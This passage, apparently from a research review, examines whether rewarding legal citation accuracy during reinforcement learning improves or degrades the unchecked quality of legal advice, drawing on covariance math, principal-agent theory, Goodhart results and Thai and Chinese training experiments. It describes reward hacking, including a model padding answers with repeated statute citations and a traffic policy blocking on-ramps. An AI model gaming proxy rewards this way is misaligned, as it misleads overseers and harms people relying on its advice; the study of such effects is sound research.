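*DeepSeekMath* also describes a variant that rewards each step of an answer. A token's advantage is then the sum of the normalised rewards from its own step and all later steps. If each citation check counted as a step, its reward would still affect the advantage of the reasoning before the citation, but a recommendation after the last citation would have an advantage of zero.

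### The covariance result

A simple model of training gives the direction in which a reward for the checked parts changes the unchecked parts. Let π₀(*y*) be the probability that the original policy writes answer *y*, and let *r*(*y*) be the reward for that answer. A policy *tilted* towards the reward with strength *b* writes *y* with probability π₀(*y*) e^(*b r*(*y*)) / *Z*(*b*), where dividing by *Z*(*b*) makes the probabilities add up to 1. At *b* = 0 this is the original policy, and a larger *b* moves more probability to answers with high rewards.

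Developers often subtract a penalty from the reward to keep the new policy close to the original model. The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over the new policy's answers, of the logarithm of how many times likelier each answer is than under the original model. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) proves that the tilted policy is the only one that maximizes average reward minus the penalty when the penalty has weight 1/*b*.

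Now let *q*(*y*) be the quality of the unchecked advice, *Q*(*b*) its average under the tilted policy, and *N*(*b*) the sum of π₀(*y*) *q*(*y*) e^(*b r*(*y*)) over all answers. Then:

*Q*(*b*) = *N*(*b*) / *Z*(*b*)

*Q*′(*b*) = *N*′/*Z* − (*N*/*Z*)(*Z*′/*Z*) = E[*qr*] − E[*q*] E[*r*] = Cov(*q*, *r*)

E stands for the average under the tilted policy. The *covariance* is the average of the products minus the product of the averages. It is positive if answers with better citations tend to give better advice.

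In the table, the products of citation score and quality average (0.4 + 0.6 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 0.25. The average citation score is 0.5 and the average quality is 0.65, so the covariance is 0.25 − 0.5 × 0.65 = −0.075. Training on citations therefore lowers the average quality of the advice. At *b* = 1, the two well-cited answers have 73% of the probability, and average quality falls from 0.65 to 0.58. As *b* grows, average quality approaches 0.5, the average for those two answers.

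If we reverse the pairing, so that the answers with genuine citations have qualities of 0.9 and 0.7 and the others have 0.4 and 0.6, the covariance becomes +0.075 and average quality rises towards 0.8. The citation score rises from 0.5 towards 1 in both cases, so a developer watching only that score could not tell which case applied.

GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which is 0.5 here, so the initial effect in the first example doubles to −0.15. The effect would still be −0.15 if the citation scores had differed by only 0.02.

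GRPO compares answers only with other answers to the same prompt, so the covariance between passing the check and quality should be measured within each prompt. Pooling answers to different questions can give it the wrong sign. Suppose that on an easy question, three answers pass the check with a quality of 0.8 and one fails with 0.9, while on a hard question, one passes with 0.3 and three fail with 0.4. Across both questions, the passing answers average 0.675 and the failing ones 0.525. But the failing answers are better on each question, so training would lower quality on both.

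### How far the result holds in real training

Biologists use the same formula for natural selection. If individuals pass on a trait unchanged, its average changes by its covariance with fitness (*The Price equation program*, 2018). In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) derive a version for language models, in which an answer's "fitness" is its new probability divided by its old one. They first simulated a policy with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each. They used the same reward function in every run, and an unrewarded trait rose if it correlated positively with what the reward measured and fell if it correlated negatively.

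They then trained a small model on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt contained a suggestion from another person, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. When at least half of the suggestions in training were right, the resulting models followed almost every wrong suggestion in a later test. Each question had four options, so a suggestion that was right half the time was better than a random guess, and following suggestions was correlated with reward.

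This experiment also shows a limit of the tilt, which treats each prompt separately. Following a wrong suggestion earns no reward, so tilting only on questions with wrong suggestions would weaken the habit of following them. The habit grew because a neural network uses the same weights for every prompt, and following suggestions was rewarded on other questions. Similarly, a model that learns to rely on landmark cases where the law is settled might also rely on them where a local ruling decides the question.

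The result also gives the rate of change only for the current policy, because the covariance changes as the mix of answers changes. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, tested how far ahead it can predict. They edited a reward model (a model that scores answers) so that it valued headings, lists or closing summaries more or less. Before training, they used samples from the current policy to compute the covariance of each feature with the change in reward. These forecasts explained 82% of the change in headings, lists and length after 200 steps. The figure excludes two of the eight edits, under which many answers grew to the length limit.

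Predictions of quality became inaccurate sooner. Wang and colleagues also used covariance to predict how each edit would affect the gap between the reward model's scores and those of stronger judges. Over the first 30 steps, the predicted ranking of the edits was nearly right, with a rank correlation of 0.94. By step 200 the order of the edits had reversed, although the predicted ranking of three ordinary upgrades to the reward model still held. A developer can therefore use the covariance measured before training as a guide to the early steps, but should measure it again later.

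### Three routes from citations to advice

The covariance does not explain why citation scores and advice quality should be linked. At least three routes could connect them.

Rewarding the checked parts can improve the unchecked parts when both rely on the same skill. For example, a model with a search tool can avoid inventing a case by opening a real one, and reading that case gives it better material for its advice. In *DeepSeekMath*, reinforcement learning on two sets of English mathematics questions also raised scores on two Chinese sets, from 84.6% to 88.8% and from 73.2% to 79.6%.

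Both sets tested mathematics, however, so they had more in common than looking up a case's page number and applying the case to a client's facts. An existence check also rewards the model for looking up a case whether or not it reads it. Skills can fail to transfer even between similar checks. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites a benchmark of 58 unfamiliar instructions on which models struggled after overfitting to a small set of checkable ones. The benchmark also showed that training with checkable rewards can help models follow new instructions.

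Competition for length and effort works in the opposite direction. If an answer may have 400 words and each case takes 40 words to cite and describe, going from three cases to six cuts the space for everything else from 280 words to 160. A model with a fixed number of searches must divide them between confirming the citations it has and looking for a closer precedent. Without a tight limit, the competition is weaker because the model can write more. But in Wang and colleagues' experiment, answers ran to the limit, which shows that a reward can lead a model to fill the extra space.

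The model can also change what it claims, choosing statements that are safe and easy to verify. In the Roth IRA example, an answer that states only the 22% bracket and the $4,400 cost passes every check but omits the comparison with her later tax rate, which the decision depends on. The woman in Illinois might get three accurate sentences on what Title VII forbids and none on whether her manager's words counted as notice.

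### When rewarded work takes effort from other work

Economists studied this problem in employment contracts long before language models existed. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) discusses a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would drill basic skills and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing, which the tests did not measure.

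In the model, an agent divides effort between a measured task and an unmeasured one, at a private cost that depends on both. Let *B*₁ be the employer's gain from a little more measured work and *B*₂ the gain from a little more unmeasured work. Suppose the agent drops *s* units of unmeasured work for each extra unit of measured work. The best bonus for measured work then has the same sign as *B*₁ − *s B*₂. If *B*₁ is 1, *B*₂ is 2 and *s* is 0.6, this equals −0.2, so the best bonus is negative and the employer should discourage the measured work even though it is useful. If the tasks support each other, *s* is negative and the bonus should be larger than it would be for the measured task alone.

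Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove that the best contract pays a fixed wage with no bonus when effort is freely interchangeable between the tasks and the job is worthless without the unmeasured task. Their example is a building contractor whose client can easily check whether the work finishes on time, but not whether the contractor was careful and gave helpful advice. The proof assumes that agents will do some work without a bonus.

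Legal advice comes close to meeting some of these assumptions. Genuine citations don't help the Illinois woman much if the answer is wrong about whether her deadline has passed. A model also discusses a client's facts to some extent without being rewarded for it, because it learned to do so before this training began. Leaving citations out of the reward would be the counterpart of a fixed wage.

The assumption about effort fits less well. A language model does not get tired or try to save effort, so it has no reason to cut its analysis when it has room for both the analysis and the checked parts. Its *s* comes from length limits, search limits and the habits that training reinforces. It could be close to zero for a model with plenty of space, or negative if the reward works mainly by improving skills that both parts use. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the outcome depends heavily on *s*,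 but only experiments can determine its value for legal advice.

### When the reward omits something valuable

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) replaces the agent's private cost with a limit on what is achievable. A person values several attributes of the world, the reward covers only some of them, and all of them draw on the same limited resources. In the paper's example, a recommendation system trades advertising revenue and engagement against diversity and community well-being, and the squares of these four attributes cannot add up to more than 100.

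The same limit with only two attributes, citation accuracy and the fit of the advice, gives the following path when the reward covers only accuracy:

| Citation accuracy | Fit of the advice | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8 | 9.6 | 12.4 |
| 6 | 8 | 14 |
| 8 | 6 | 14 |
| 9.6 | 2.8 | 12.4 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 |

Value rises at first because accuracy had been neglected and could improve a little with only a small loss of fit. Later, each further gain in accuracy adds less value than the resulting loss of fit takes away. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the optimisation settles at one point, every attribute omitted from the reward ends at its minimum. They also give conditions under which total value eventually falls below any chosen level, whichever attributes the reward includes. Roughly, the conditions are that going far enough in any direction becomes impossible or undesirable, and that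 an omitted attribute can get bad enough to bring total value that low.

Advice can get bad enough, since a client who relies on it may lose her claim or her savings. The resource limit is more doubtful, because it assumes that the model cannot keep improving its citations without making its advice worse. A model that learns to read its sources may improve both. The theorems also describe optimisation run to completion, whereas a developer can stop after a few hundred steps.

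Another of their theorems shows that small initial increases in the reward also increase total value, if the reward includes the attributes where improvement currently adds the most value and the optimiser does not waste resources. On this reasoning, a model that invents a quarter of its citations gains more from a citation reward than one that invents 1%, and the developer should change the reward once citations are no longer the weak point.

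### When a correlation breaks

Many rewards work because they track quality in ordinary behaviour. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) calls a reward a *correlated proxy* if it correlates positively with the true reward under the original policy. It defines reward hacking as optimising such a proxy and ending up with less true reward than the original policy earned. In a traffic simulator, for example, high average speed normally goes with short journeys. But a policy trained to maximise average speed learned to make cars block the on-ramps, which kept motorway traffic fast and left the drivers behind them stuck.

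Mildly optimising a proxy that correlates with quality often improves quality. Suppose a model writes three kinds of answer to a legal question. Careless answers cite invented cases and have a citation score of 0 and a quality of 0.3. Careful answers reason from the closest precedent and have a quality of 0.8, but their citation score is only 0.8 because the database lacks an unpublished ruling they cite. Landmark answers cite only famous cases that do not fit the facts, and have a citation score of 1 and a quality of 0.2. The covariance between citation score and quality starts at +0.08.

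| Tilt *b* | Careless | Careful | Landmark | Average citation score | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 35% | 5% | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| 4 | 5% | 72% | 23% | 0.81 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 0% | 49% | 51% | 0.90 | 0.49 |
| 15 | 0% | 26% | 74% | 0.95 | 0.36 |

At first, training mostly replaces careless answers with careful ones, and quality rises. Once the careless answers are almost gone, training can raise the citation score only by replacing careful answers with landmark answers.

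*Iterative Data Smoothing* (2024) notes that researchers have seen the same rise and fall with learned reward models. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) explains that such a reward model learns from the original policy's answers and becomes unreliable on answers unlike them. A database lookup gives the same result for a citation whichever policy wrote it, so it does not become unreliable in this way. In the table, each answer's score stays the same and only the mix of answers changes.

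Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower bound on the true gain. Let *P* and *T* be the gains in proxy and true reward, each in standard deviations under the original policy, and let ρ be the correlation between the two rewards there. *D* is the *chi-squared divergence*, the average over the new policy's answers of (new probability / original probability) − 1. Then:

*T* ≥ (*P* − √((1 − ρ²) *D*)) / ρ

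In the four-answer example with the reversed pairing, ρ is 0.83. If training raises the share of well-cited answers from 50% to 75%, *P* is 0.5 and *D* is 0.25. The bound guarantees a gain of 0.27 standard deviations, or about 0.05 in quality, and the actual gain is 0.075. If the model had reached the same citation score with answers that were rare in the original policy, *D* could be 1, and the bound would then be negative and would not guarantee any gain.

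The theorem requires a positive correlation and a new policy that writes nothing the original could not have written. Language models technically satisfy the second condition because they give every text some probability, but rare texts make *D* large. A developer cannot assume that the correlation is positive for legal advice. It is negative in the original four-answer example, so the citation score would not count as a proxy there. To find the correlation, a developer needs experts to rate the advice in a sample of answers.

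The bound is a reason to penalise chi-squared divergence instead of KL divergence. An answer that becomes 1,000 times more likely contributes 999 to the chi-squared average but only 6.9 to the KL average, so the KL penalty does much less to limit rare, high-scoring answers. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) argues that a KL penalty does not protect against errors in the reward when they are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are fairly common. A citation score between 0 and 1 cannot have extreme errors, but an uncapped count of citations might.

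Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties on a language model, with a small reward model as the proxy and a larger one standing in for the true reward. The original policy scored 16.37 on the larger model. Training without a penalty lowered the score to 9.16, while a KL penalty raised it slightly to 16.81 and a chi-squared penalty to 16.94. The penalty results use the best strength for each penalty, which the researchers found using the larger model's scores. A developer who has only citation scores cannot choose the strength this way.

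## Training experiments that rewarded legal citations

Two groups of researchers have trained legal models with a reward for citations and measured the effect on the rest of the answer. One group, in Thailand, removed the reward for answer quality, leaving only the citation rewards. The other, in China, added a citation reward to training that already rewarded correct legal conclusions.

### Thai models with and without a reward for the answer

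*Can Group Relative Policy Optimization Improve Thai Legal Reasoning and Question Answering?* trained three 7-billion-parameter models on questions about Thai company and commercial law. Each prompt contained a question and up to ten provisions retrieved by a search program. The model wrote its reasoning, then its answer, then a list of the provisions it relied on. It identified each provision by a number given in the prompt, so it did not have to recall any citations. It did have to choose the relevant provisions from those supplied, which is a harder test than checking only that a cited provision exists.

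The three citation rewards (for format, supplied provisions and F1) added up to at most 2.5 points. The researchers also tried two rewards for the answer itself. In one, a larger language model compared the answer with a reference answer and gave up to 1 point for *coverage* (how much of the reference the answer contains) and 1 point for not contradicting the reference. In the other, a program gave up to 1 point for similarity in meaning to the reference.

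Suppose the question is how a company director resigns. One answer states the rule correctly and another states it wrongly, but both cite the right provisions. Each earns 2.5 points from the citation rewards. The judge's reward can raise the correct answer's total to 4.5 points, but the wrong answer stays at 2.5.

The researchers trained only one of the three models, OpenThaiGPT1.5, on citation rewards alone. The table shows its scores on new questions about company and commercial law. GPT-4o graded coverage and *consistency*, which is the share of answers that do not contradict the reference.

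| Training | Citation F1 | Coverage | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.430 | 0.556 | 0.823 |
| Imitating reference answers | 0.561 | 0.593 | 0.837 |
| GRPO, citation rewards only | 0.670 | 0.548 | 0.804 |
| GRPO, citations and judged answer | 0.720 | 0.668 | 0.871 |
| GRPO, citations and similarity | 0.702 | 0.721 | 0.855 |
| GRPO, citations and both answer rewards | 0.691 | 0.611 | 0.853 |

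Training with citation rewards alone raised citation F1 by 56%, but coverage and consistency fell. Adding the judged answer reward improved the answers and raised citation F1 further. The researchers conclude that the parts of an answer are linked, and that optimising citations alone harms overall quality.

### How strong the evidence of harm is

The drops are small. Coverage fell by 0.007, and the number of answers contradicting the reference rose from about 177 to 196 per 1,000. Both changes are larger than the variation between runs, which had standard deviations of at most 0.009. But the three runs repeated only the test, using the same trained model. Repeating the training with the same rewards might have produced slightly better answers instead of slightly worse ones.

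Other results in the study show that coverage can change this much for reasons unrelated to citation rewards. When the researchers trained another of the models, Qwen2.5, to imitate reference answers, its coverage fell from 0.591 to 0.583 and its consistency from 0.840 to 0.834. OpenThaiGPT1.5 reached a coverage of 0.611 when trained with both answer rewards together, well below its coverage with either reward alone. The researchers suspect that the two rewards interfered with each other because they were added without being balanced.

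They also tested the models on rulings from the Thai Revenue Department, which were not in the training data. These questions are harder. Each ruling relies on 2.62 provisions on average, compared with one for each company-law question. All three scores fell after training on citation rewards alone:

| Measure on tax rulings | Before training | After training | Standard deviation before training |
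|---|---|---|---|
| Citation F1 | 0.185 | 0.166 | 0.025 |
| Coverage | 0.337 | 0.313 | 0.052 |
| Consistency | 0.540 | 0.533 | 0.085 |

Each drop is smaller than the standard deviation of the original model's scores, so chance could explain all three. The search program also missed many of the provisions needed for these questions, which capped citation F1 at about 0.48 for any model.

The grading adds more uncertainty. On a sample of 200 company-law answers, GPT-4o's coverage grades had an F1 of 0.88. Random grading mistakes would affect the trained and untrained models alike, but even a slight bias in GPT-4o's grades toward one style of answer could produce a difference of 0.007. The reference answers for company law also average only about 75 characters, so coverage mostly measures whether an answer states one brief rule. It does not measure whether advice fits a client's circumstances.

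The study therefore gives only weak evidence that citation rewards made the answers worse. It gives stronger evidence that the rewards didn't improve the answers, because citation F1 rose by more than half while neither measure of the answer rose. By the covariance result, answers with better citations were apparently no better in other respects.

All three versions with an answer reward had a higher citation F1 than the version without one. This is harder to explain, because covariance is the same in both directions, so if rewarding citations does nothing for answers, rewarding answers should at first do nothing for citations. Part of the reason may be that the model chooses its citations after writing the answer, so a better answer helps it choose them. When the researchers moved the citations ahead of the answer and trained with the similarity reward, citation F1 fell from 0.702 to 0.655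 and coverage from 0.721 to 0.707. This evidence is also tentative, because it comes from a single comparison.

The similarity reward worked better on company-law questions than on tax rulings. On company-law questions, answers that resembled the reference also tended to cover it, and training on similarity gave the highest coverage in the table. On tax rulings, similarity was almost unrelated to coverage, and the same training lowered OpenThaiGPT1.5's coverage from 0.337 to 0.250, though Typhoon2 improved slightly. Training with the similarity reward took 104 GPU hours and cost about $85, compared with 264 hours and about $216 for the judge.

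### A reward for genuine statutes

Hu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, to imitate reasoning and answers for 2.7 million Chinese court cases. They tested it on ChJGBench, a benchmark of 3,462 real cases. The benchmark's Law measure is an F1 score comparing the statutes the model applies with those the court applied. This supervised training alone raised the Law score from 0.315 to 0.667.

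The researchers then trained the model further with GRPO. They used *primary rewards*, which match the legal tasks in the benchmark, and added one reward for citing authentic statutes in its reasoning. The check uses a small language model called SimBERT to find the official provision closest in meaning to each quotation, then compares the two on wording, article number and statute name. The reward is the share of citations that pass, with repeated citations counted each time.

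One of the researchers' cases concerns a man who sold petrol without a licence and later turned himself in. Suppose the model correctly quotes Article 225 of the Criminal Law, on illegal business operations, then quotes the rule on voluntary surrender but cites it as Article 68. SimBERT matches the quoted text to Article 67, so the article number is wrong and the reward is 1/2. If the model also correctly quotes Article 64, on recovering illegal gains, the reward rises to 2/3, even though the court did not list that article among the applicable provisions.

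### More citations without better law

The researchers kept the authenticity reward on throughout GRPO training and compared the result with the model they had started from:

| Measure | Supervised training only | After continuous GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticity reward | 0.542 | 0.934 |
| Law score | 0.667 | 0.669 |
| Statute citations per response | 3.18 | 12.46 |
| Mentions of each correct and relevant statute | 1.21 | 4.87 |

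The number of citations and the number of mentions per correct statute both roughly quadrupled. Most of the new citations were therefore repeats, which lowered the share of citations that were false.

Repetition could account for nearly nine-tenths of the rise in score from 0.542 to 0.934. At first, an average response had 3.18 citations, of which about 1.46 were false. If the model had kept those false citations and added only genuine ones until it reached 12.46 citations per response, its score would have been about 0.88. The rest of the rise suggests that the model may also have made somewhat fewer false citations. This calculation is approximate because the reward averages the share of genuine citations in each response and gives 0 to responses without citations.

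The primary rewards did not prevent the padding because Law compares sets of statutes, which count each statute only once. Citing Article 225 nine times gives the same Law score as citing it once. Listing irrelevant statutes in the conclusion would lower the score, so the reward favored repeating relevant statutes over adding new ones.

With the primary rewards still on, the model kept its ability to identify the right law but padded its reasoning with repeated citations. The experiment did not test what would happen without those rewards.

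It is also unclear whether the authenticity reward held the Law score back. Testing this would require comparing this run with GRPO using only the primary rewards, on the same cases. The researchers ran GRPO that way but reported its average score across all the benchmark's tasks, which rose only from 0.7667 to 0.7684. Ordinary GRPO therefore improved the model very little even without a citation reward, which may partly explain the flat Law score. When the researchers added six extra rewards at once, covering format, style and statutes, the average was 0.7671. They suggest that the extra rewards may have conflicted with one another, although a difference of 0.0013 between single runs could easily be chance. Switching each extra reward off once it stopped helping gave better results.

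### Training on citations without a reward for correct answers

Some experiments removed the reward for correct answers. Sahoo and Shenk instead rewarded a model for citations, legal terms and length, and it largely stopped giving a final yes or no. Its citations per response rose from 0.056 to 0.609, but they were not very varied. The researchers found 12 case names in 84 test responses, and five were *Boxx v. Long*. They regard this as a sign that the model was repeating a memorised pattern.

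All 12 citations passed a format check, but that does not show that the cases exist. One was *Bowers v. Hardy*, which resembles the real Supreme Court case *Bowers v. Hardwick*. Some of the odd names arose because the extraction program keeps only one word for each party, turning *United States v. Scott* into "States v. Scott". The researchers therefore do not treat the results as a fabrication rate, and say that each name would have to be checked against the full response and a case database.

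*Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards* (2024), an older study outside law, found a milder version of the same trade-off. It compared models trained for correct answers with models trained for good citations. Both were trained with rejection sampling, in which a model writes several answers and then learns from the highest-scoring ones. On questions that need long answers, the models trained only for citations cited better but included fewer of the correct facts. The models trained only for correctness wrote longer answers that included more of the facts, but the quality of their citations fell quickly.

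The long-answer experiment agrees with the Thai result that better citations do not always bring better answers. Correctness fell in the long-answer experiment, which also makes the small drops in the Thai experiment somewhat more believable. But the long-answer experiment used different questions, an older training method and another measure of quality, so it cannot show how large the effect would be in legal advice.

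### Citation rewards that accompany answer rewards

Developers are more likely to combine a citation reward with other rewards than to use it alone. The most direct tests of such combinations are outside law, and their results differ.

The clearest improvement comes from *MCite-RL* (2026), which trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about images of documents. The model had to mark the part of the image that supported its answer. The reward was the overlap between the marked area and a reference area, divided by the total area they covered together. Without the citation rewards, citation precision fell from 36.05% to 20.56% and answer accuracy from 60.00% to 54.20%.

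This reward required the model to find the evidence. A legal equivalent would reward it for identifying the passage of an opinion that supports a statement. Checking only that a cited opinion exists would require much less of the model. In the Thai study, citation F1 also measured relevance, but rewarding relevant evidence did not guarantee better answers. One difference between the studies is that *MCite-RL* removed the citation rewards from a larger set of rewards, while the Thai study kept only the citation rewards.

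The weight of the citation reward matters too. *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) trained agents to search for answers that depend on several intermediate facts, such as the identity of a person the question does not name. The agents could earn an extra reward for identifying these people or things, supporting the facts with citations and connecting them to the final answer. A model with 4 billion parameters performed better as the weight of the extra reward rose from 0 to 0.3, then worse as it rose towards 0.5. The researchers suggest that a large weight distracted the model from finding the correct answer.

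They also gave the extra reward only when the final answer was correct, so good citations could not make up for a wrong answer but still helped to rank the correct ones. A developer could do the same for a tax calculation with a known result. But for the Illinois woman's question, the developer would first need to know whether her manager's words counted as notice.

In a third experiment, the citation reward made little difference. *DR Tulu* (2025) trained a model to write long research answers, using grading criteria that changed during training. At step 650, the researchers made two copies of the model and continued training both to step 1300, with a citation reward for only one of them. That copy averaged 60.6 on four benchmarks, and the other averaged 61.2.

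| Benchmark | With citation reward | Without citation reward |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 42.7 | 44.7 |
| ResearchQA | 71.0 | 71.9 |
| SQAv2 | 86.4 | 86.7 |
| DRB | 42.1 | 41.4 |

The researchers conclude that the grading criteria produced most of the improvement. But both copies had received the citation reward for the first 650 steps, so the comparison cannot show whether the reward helped early in training. By step 650, the model may already have learned most of what it could from the reward. The 0.6-point difference also comes from only one pair of runs.

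### Larger models and commercial systems

No published experiment appears to have isolated the effect of a citation reward in a large legal model. In *Legal∆*, Dai, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained models with 7 and 14 billion parameters on several Chinese legal tasks, rewarding correct answers about charges, sentences, compensation and the applicable statutes. In one version of the 14-billion-parameter model, trained using GRPO with ordinary rewards for correctness, the F1 score for choosing statutes rose only from 84.73 to 85.09, while accuracy in predicting sentences rose from 45.10% to 56.20%. Because the rewards covered both tasks, the experiment does not show what rewarding statutes alone would do.

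Cai and colleagues included citation standards in their reward only as one criterion within the "legal validity" score, which could add at most 0.2 points, compared with 0.9 for a correct answer. Their results therefore do not isolate the effect of rewarding citations.

*Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) used direct preference optimization (DPO) to train models to prefer genuine legal citations over altered ones. DPO trains a model on pairs of answers to make the better answer in each pair more likely. A program created the pairs by corrupting verified citations. The method distinguished genuine citations from altered ones with 99.7% accuracy. But the researchers warn that surface form was largely enough to tell them apart, so the figure does not show that this training can replace legal expertise. A model could learn to recognise how the program altered citations without learning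 which authority answers a question.

In the best-known commercial example, the legal AI company Harvey used OpenAI's reinforcement fine-tuning service for legal document analysis and improved its F1 score for citation extraction by 20%, according to VentureBeat. The model matched GPT-4o's accuracy and ran faster. These claims come from OpenAI, which sold the service. VentureBeat does not give the original score or say whether the 20% is a relative increase or a gain in percentage points.

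Extracting citations is also easier to check than giving advice, because the correct citations are already in the document. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning use cases* recommends the service only for clear tasks with verifiable answers. Harvey's result therefore shows that a citation reward can improve a narrow task that it measures directly, but not whether the model became better at deciding which authority applies to a client's facts. OpenAI is now winding down the fine-tuning platform and no longer accepts new users, so most outside researchers cannot use it to find out.

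## Whether fewer fabricated citations mean fewer errors of legal reasoning

A model that stops inventing cases has corrected one kind of error. Whether its advice has improved overall also depends on how its other errors have changed, and checking that cited cases exist does not measure those.

### An error account for one memo

Suppose the Illinois woman takes her problem to a lawyer, who asks a model for a memo on whether she can still sue. In this version, her manager told her plainly at the meeting 330 days ago that the company had decided to dismiss her. The memo could go wrong in at least five ways:

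| Type of error | Example |
|---|---|
| Fabricated authority | The memo cites an invented appeal decision for the rule that only written notice starts the clock |
| Misrepresented authority | It cites *Ricks* for the rule that time runs from the last day of work |
| Wrong rule without a citation | It states that the deadline pauses while she pursues a grievance inside the company |
| Missed adverse authority | It never mentions *Chardon*, which counted time from a notice given before the jobs ended |
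| Misapplied rule | It states the *Ricks* rule correctly, then counts from the letter although the manager had already told her |

An existence check catches only fabricated authorities. To avoid double counting, each faulty passage counts once, under the first heading that fits, so an invented case cited for a wrong rule counts as a fabricated authority. If the model deletes the case but keeps the rule, the passage becomes a wrong rule without a citation, and the total number of faulty passages stays the same. If the rule was right, deleting the case removes the error.

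Suppose a memo contains ten errors, four of them invented cases, and a reward for real citations eliminates those four. The remaining errors could change in several ways. The numbers below are hypothetical, and the last row assumes a lawyer who reads every cited case and finds every fabricated or misrepresented authority, but no other errors.

| | Before training | Total error falls | Errors relocate | Unchanged but harder to notice |
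|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated authority | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Misrepresented authority | 2 | 1 | 6 | 2 |
| Wrong rule without a citation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Missed adverse authority | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Misapplied rule | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| **Total** | 10 | 4 | 10 | 10 |
| **Left after the lawyer's review** | 4 | 3 | 4 | 8 |

Where errors move, the model has replaced each invented case with a real one that does not support the sentence citing it. The lawyer can still find these errors, but she has to read the cases instead of just looking them up. Where errors become harder to notice, the model has dropped citations, left out unfavourable cases and reasoned badly from good ones. The lawyer has nothing to look up, and twice as many errors reach the client as before.

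If training had removed the four invented cases and changed nothing else, the total number of errors would have fallen to six. But this lawyer would still have missed the same four errors, so her client would be no better off. A client without a lawyer, who can only look up whether the cases exist, would have found four errors before training and none afterwards. That client would also lose a useful warning, since finding an invented case is good reason to distrust the rest of the memo.

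The account treats all errors as equal, but their consequences differ. A lawyer who cites an invented case may be fined, while a client may lose her claim if her lawyer counts a deadline from the wrong date.

### False statements about real cases

Early measurements of legal hallucination mostly concerned real cases. In *Large Legal Fictions*, Dahl and colleagues (2024) asked models from 2023 more than 800,000 verifiable questions. GPT-4 hallucinated on 58% of them, GPT-3.5 on 69% and Llama 2 on 88%, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026). Much better models have since replaced these, so the rates are out of date.

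One of the tasks gave a model the citation and year of a real case and asked for its main holding. The 300 model-written statements in the benchmark by Liu and colleagues came from this task, and only 42 of them were correct. The 300 may not be typical of the whole set, but they show that models can often misstate the holdings of real cases.

Legal research companies responded with *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), in which a program searches a legal database and gives the model the documents it finds before the model answers. In *Hallucination-Free?* (2024, published in a journal in 2025), Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested three such products with 202 preregistered questions. The 17% to 33% range for commercial tools comes from this study.

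The researchers graded each answer for *correctness*, meaning whether it was true and relevant, and each correct answer for *groundedness*, meaning whether its sources supported it. Applied to the question of when the Illinois woman's time limit starts, their categories would work like this:

| Answer | Category | Overall label |
|---|---|---|
| When the employer communicates its decision, citing *Ricks* | Correct and grounded | Accurate |
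| When the employer communicates its decision, citing *Griggs* | Correct but misgrounded | Hallucinated |
| When the employer communicates its decision, with no citation | Correct but ungrounded | Incomplete |
| On her last day of work, whatever the citation | Incorrect | Hallucinated |
| The tool declines to answer | Refusal | Incomplete |

If the cited case is real, an existence check passes both a misgrounded answer, which states the right rule but cites a case that doesn't support it, and an incorrect answer, which states the wrong rule.

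Lexis+ AI hallucinated on 17% of the questions and answered 65% accurately. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research hallucinated on 33% and answered 42% accurately. Among complete answers, about 21% of Lexis's and 44% of Westlaw's were hallucinated. Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated about as often as Lexis+ AI, but more than 60% of its answers were incomplete, so it avoided many errors by not giving a supported answer.

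LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations. Magesh and colleagues point out that a tool that linked to *Brown v. Board of Education* in reply to every question would also meet that standard. In an example from before the main test, Lexis+ AI gave the abortion rule from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. It cited a different case that was real and still good law but described the old rule.

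Users report the same problem. In *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), a US public defender describes asking the Westlaw and Lexis tools whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity as a defence. The answer might be that it does on certain conditions, but the case cited for that rule does not contain it.

GPT-4 without a database hallucinated on 43% of the same questions, according to LLRX. Westlaw's product apparently also ran on GPT-4, so its lower rate of 33% is the closest these results come to showing the effect of giving the same model real authorities. The drop suggests that access to them reduces total error but leaves most of it in place. The comparison is rough because the product also used different instructions and processing.

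The results do not show what caused the errors, because the researchers did not grade the sources of incorrect answers. A false rule counts as one incorrect answer whether the tool invented a case for it, misread a real one or cited nothing. The researchers also graded a partial answer as correct if everything in it was true, so a tool could omit an adverse case without penalty. LLRX describes such an omission in a law school exam, where OpenAI's o3 applied the *Chevron* doctrine, on how far courts defer to government agencies, although the Supreme Court had overruled it in *Loper Bright* a month after the model's training data ended.

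These products date from spring 2024. In a July 2025 comparison by the testing company Vals AI, legal tools were 78% to 81% accurate, ChatGPT with web search 80% and lawyers 69%, according to LLRX. About one in five AI answers was therefore still wrong in some way, though not necessarily in its citations, because the accuracy score covers more than those.

### Which misstatements are easiest to miss

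If models invent fewer cases but misrepresent more real ones, the damage depends on how often readers notice. *When Citations Mislead?* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026) tested how well language models notice these misrepresentations. Its benchmark, PARCEL, uses *explanatory parentheticals*, the short notes that lawyers put after a citation to say what the case decided, such as "(holding that time runs from notice)".

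They built it in three steps:

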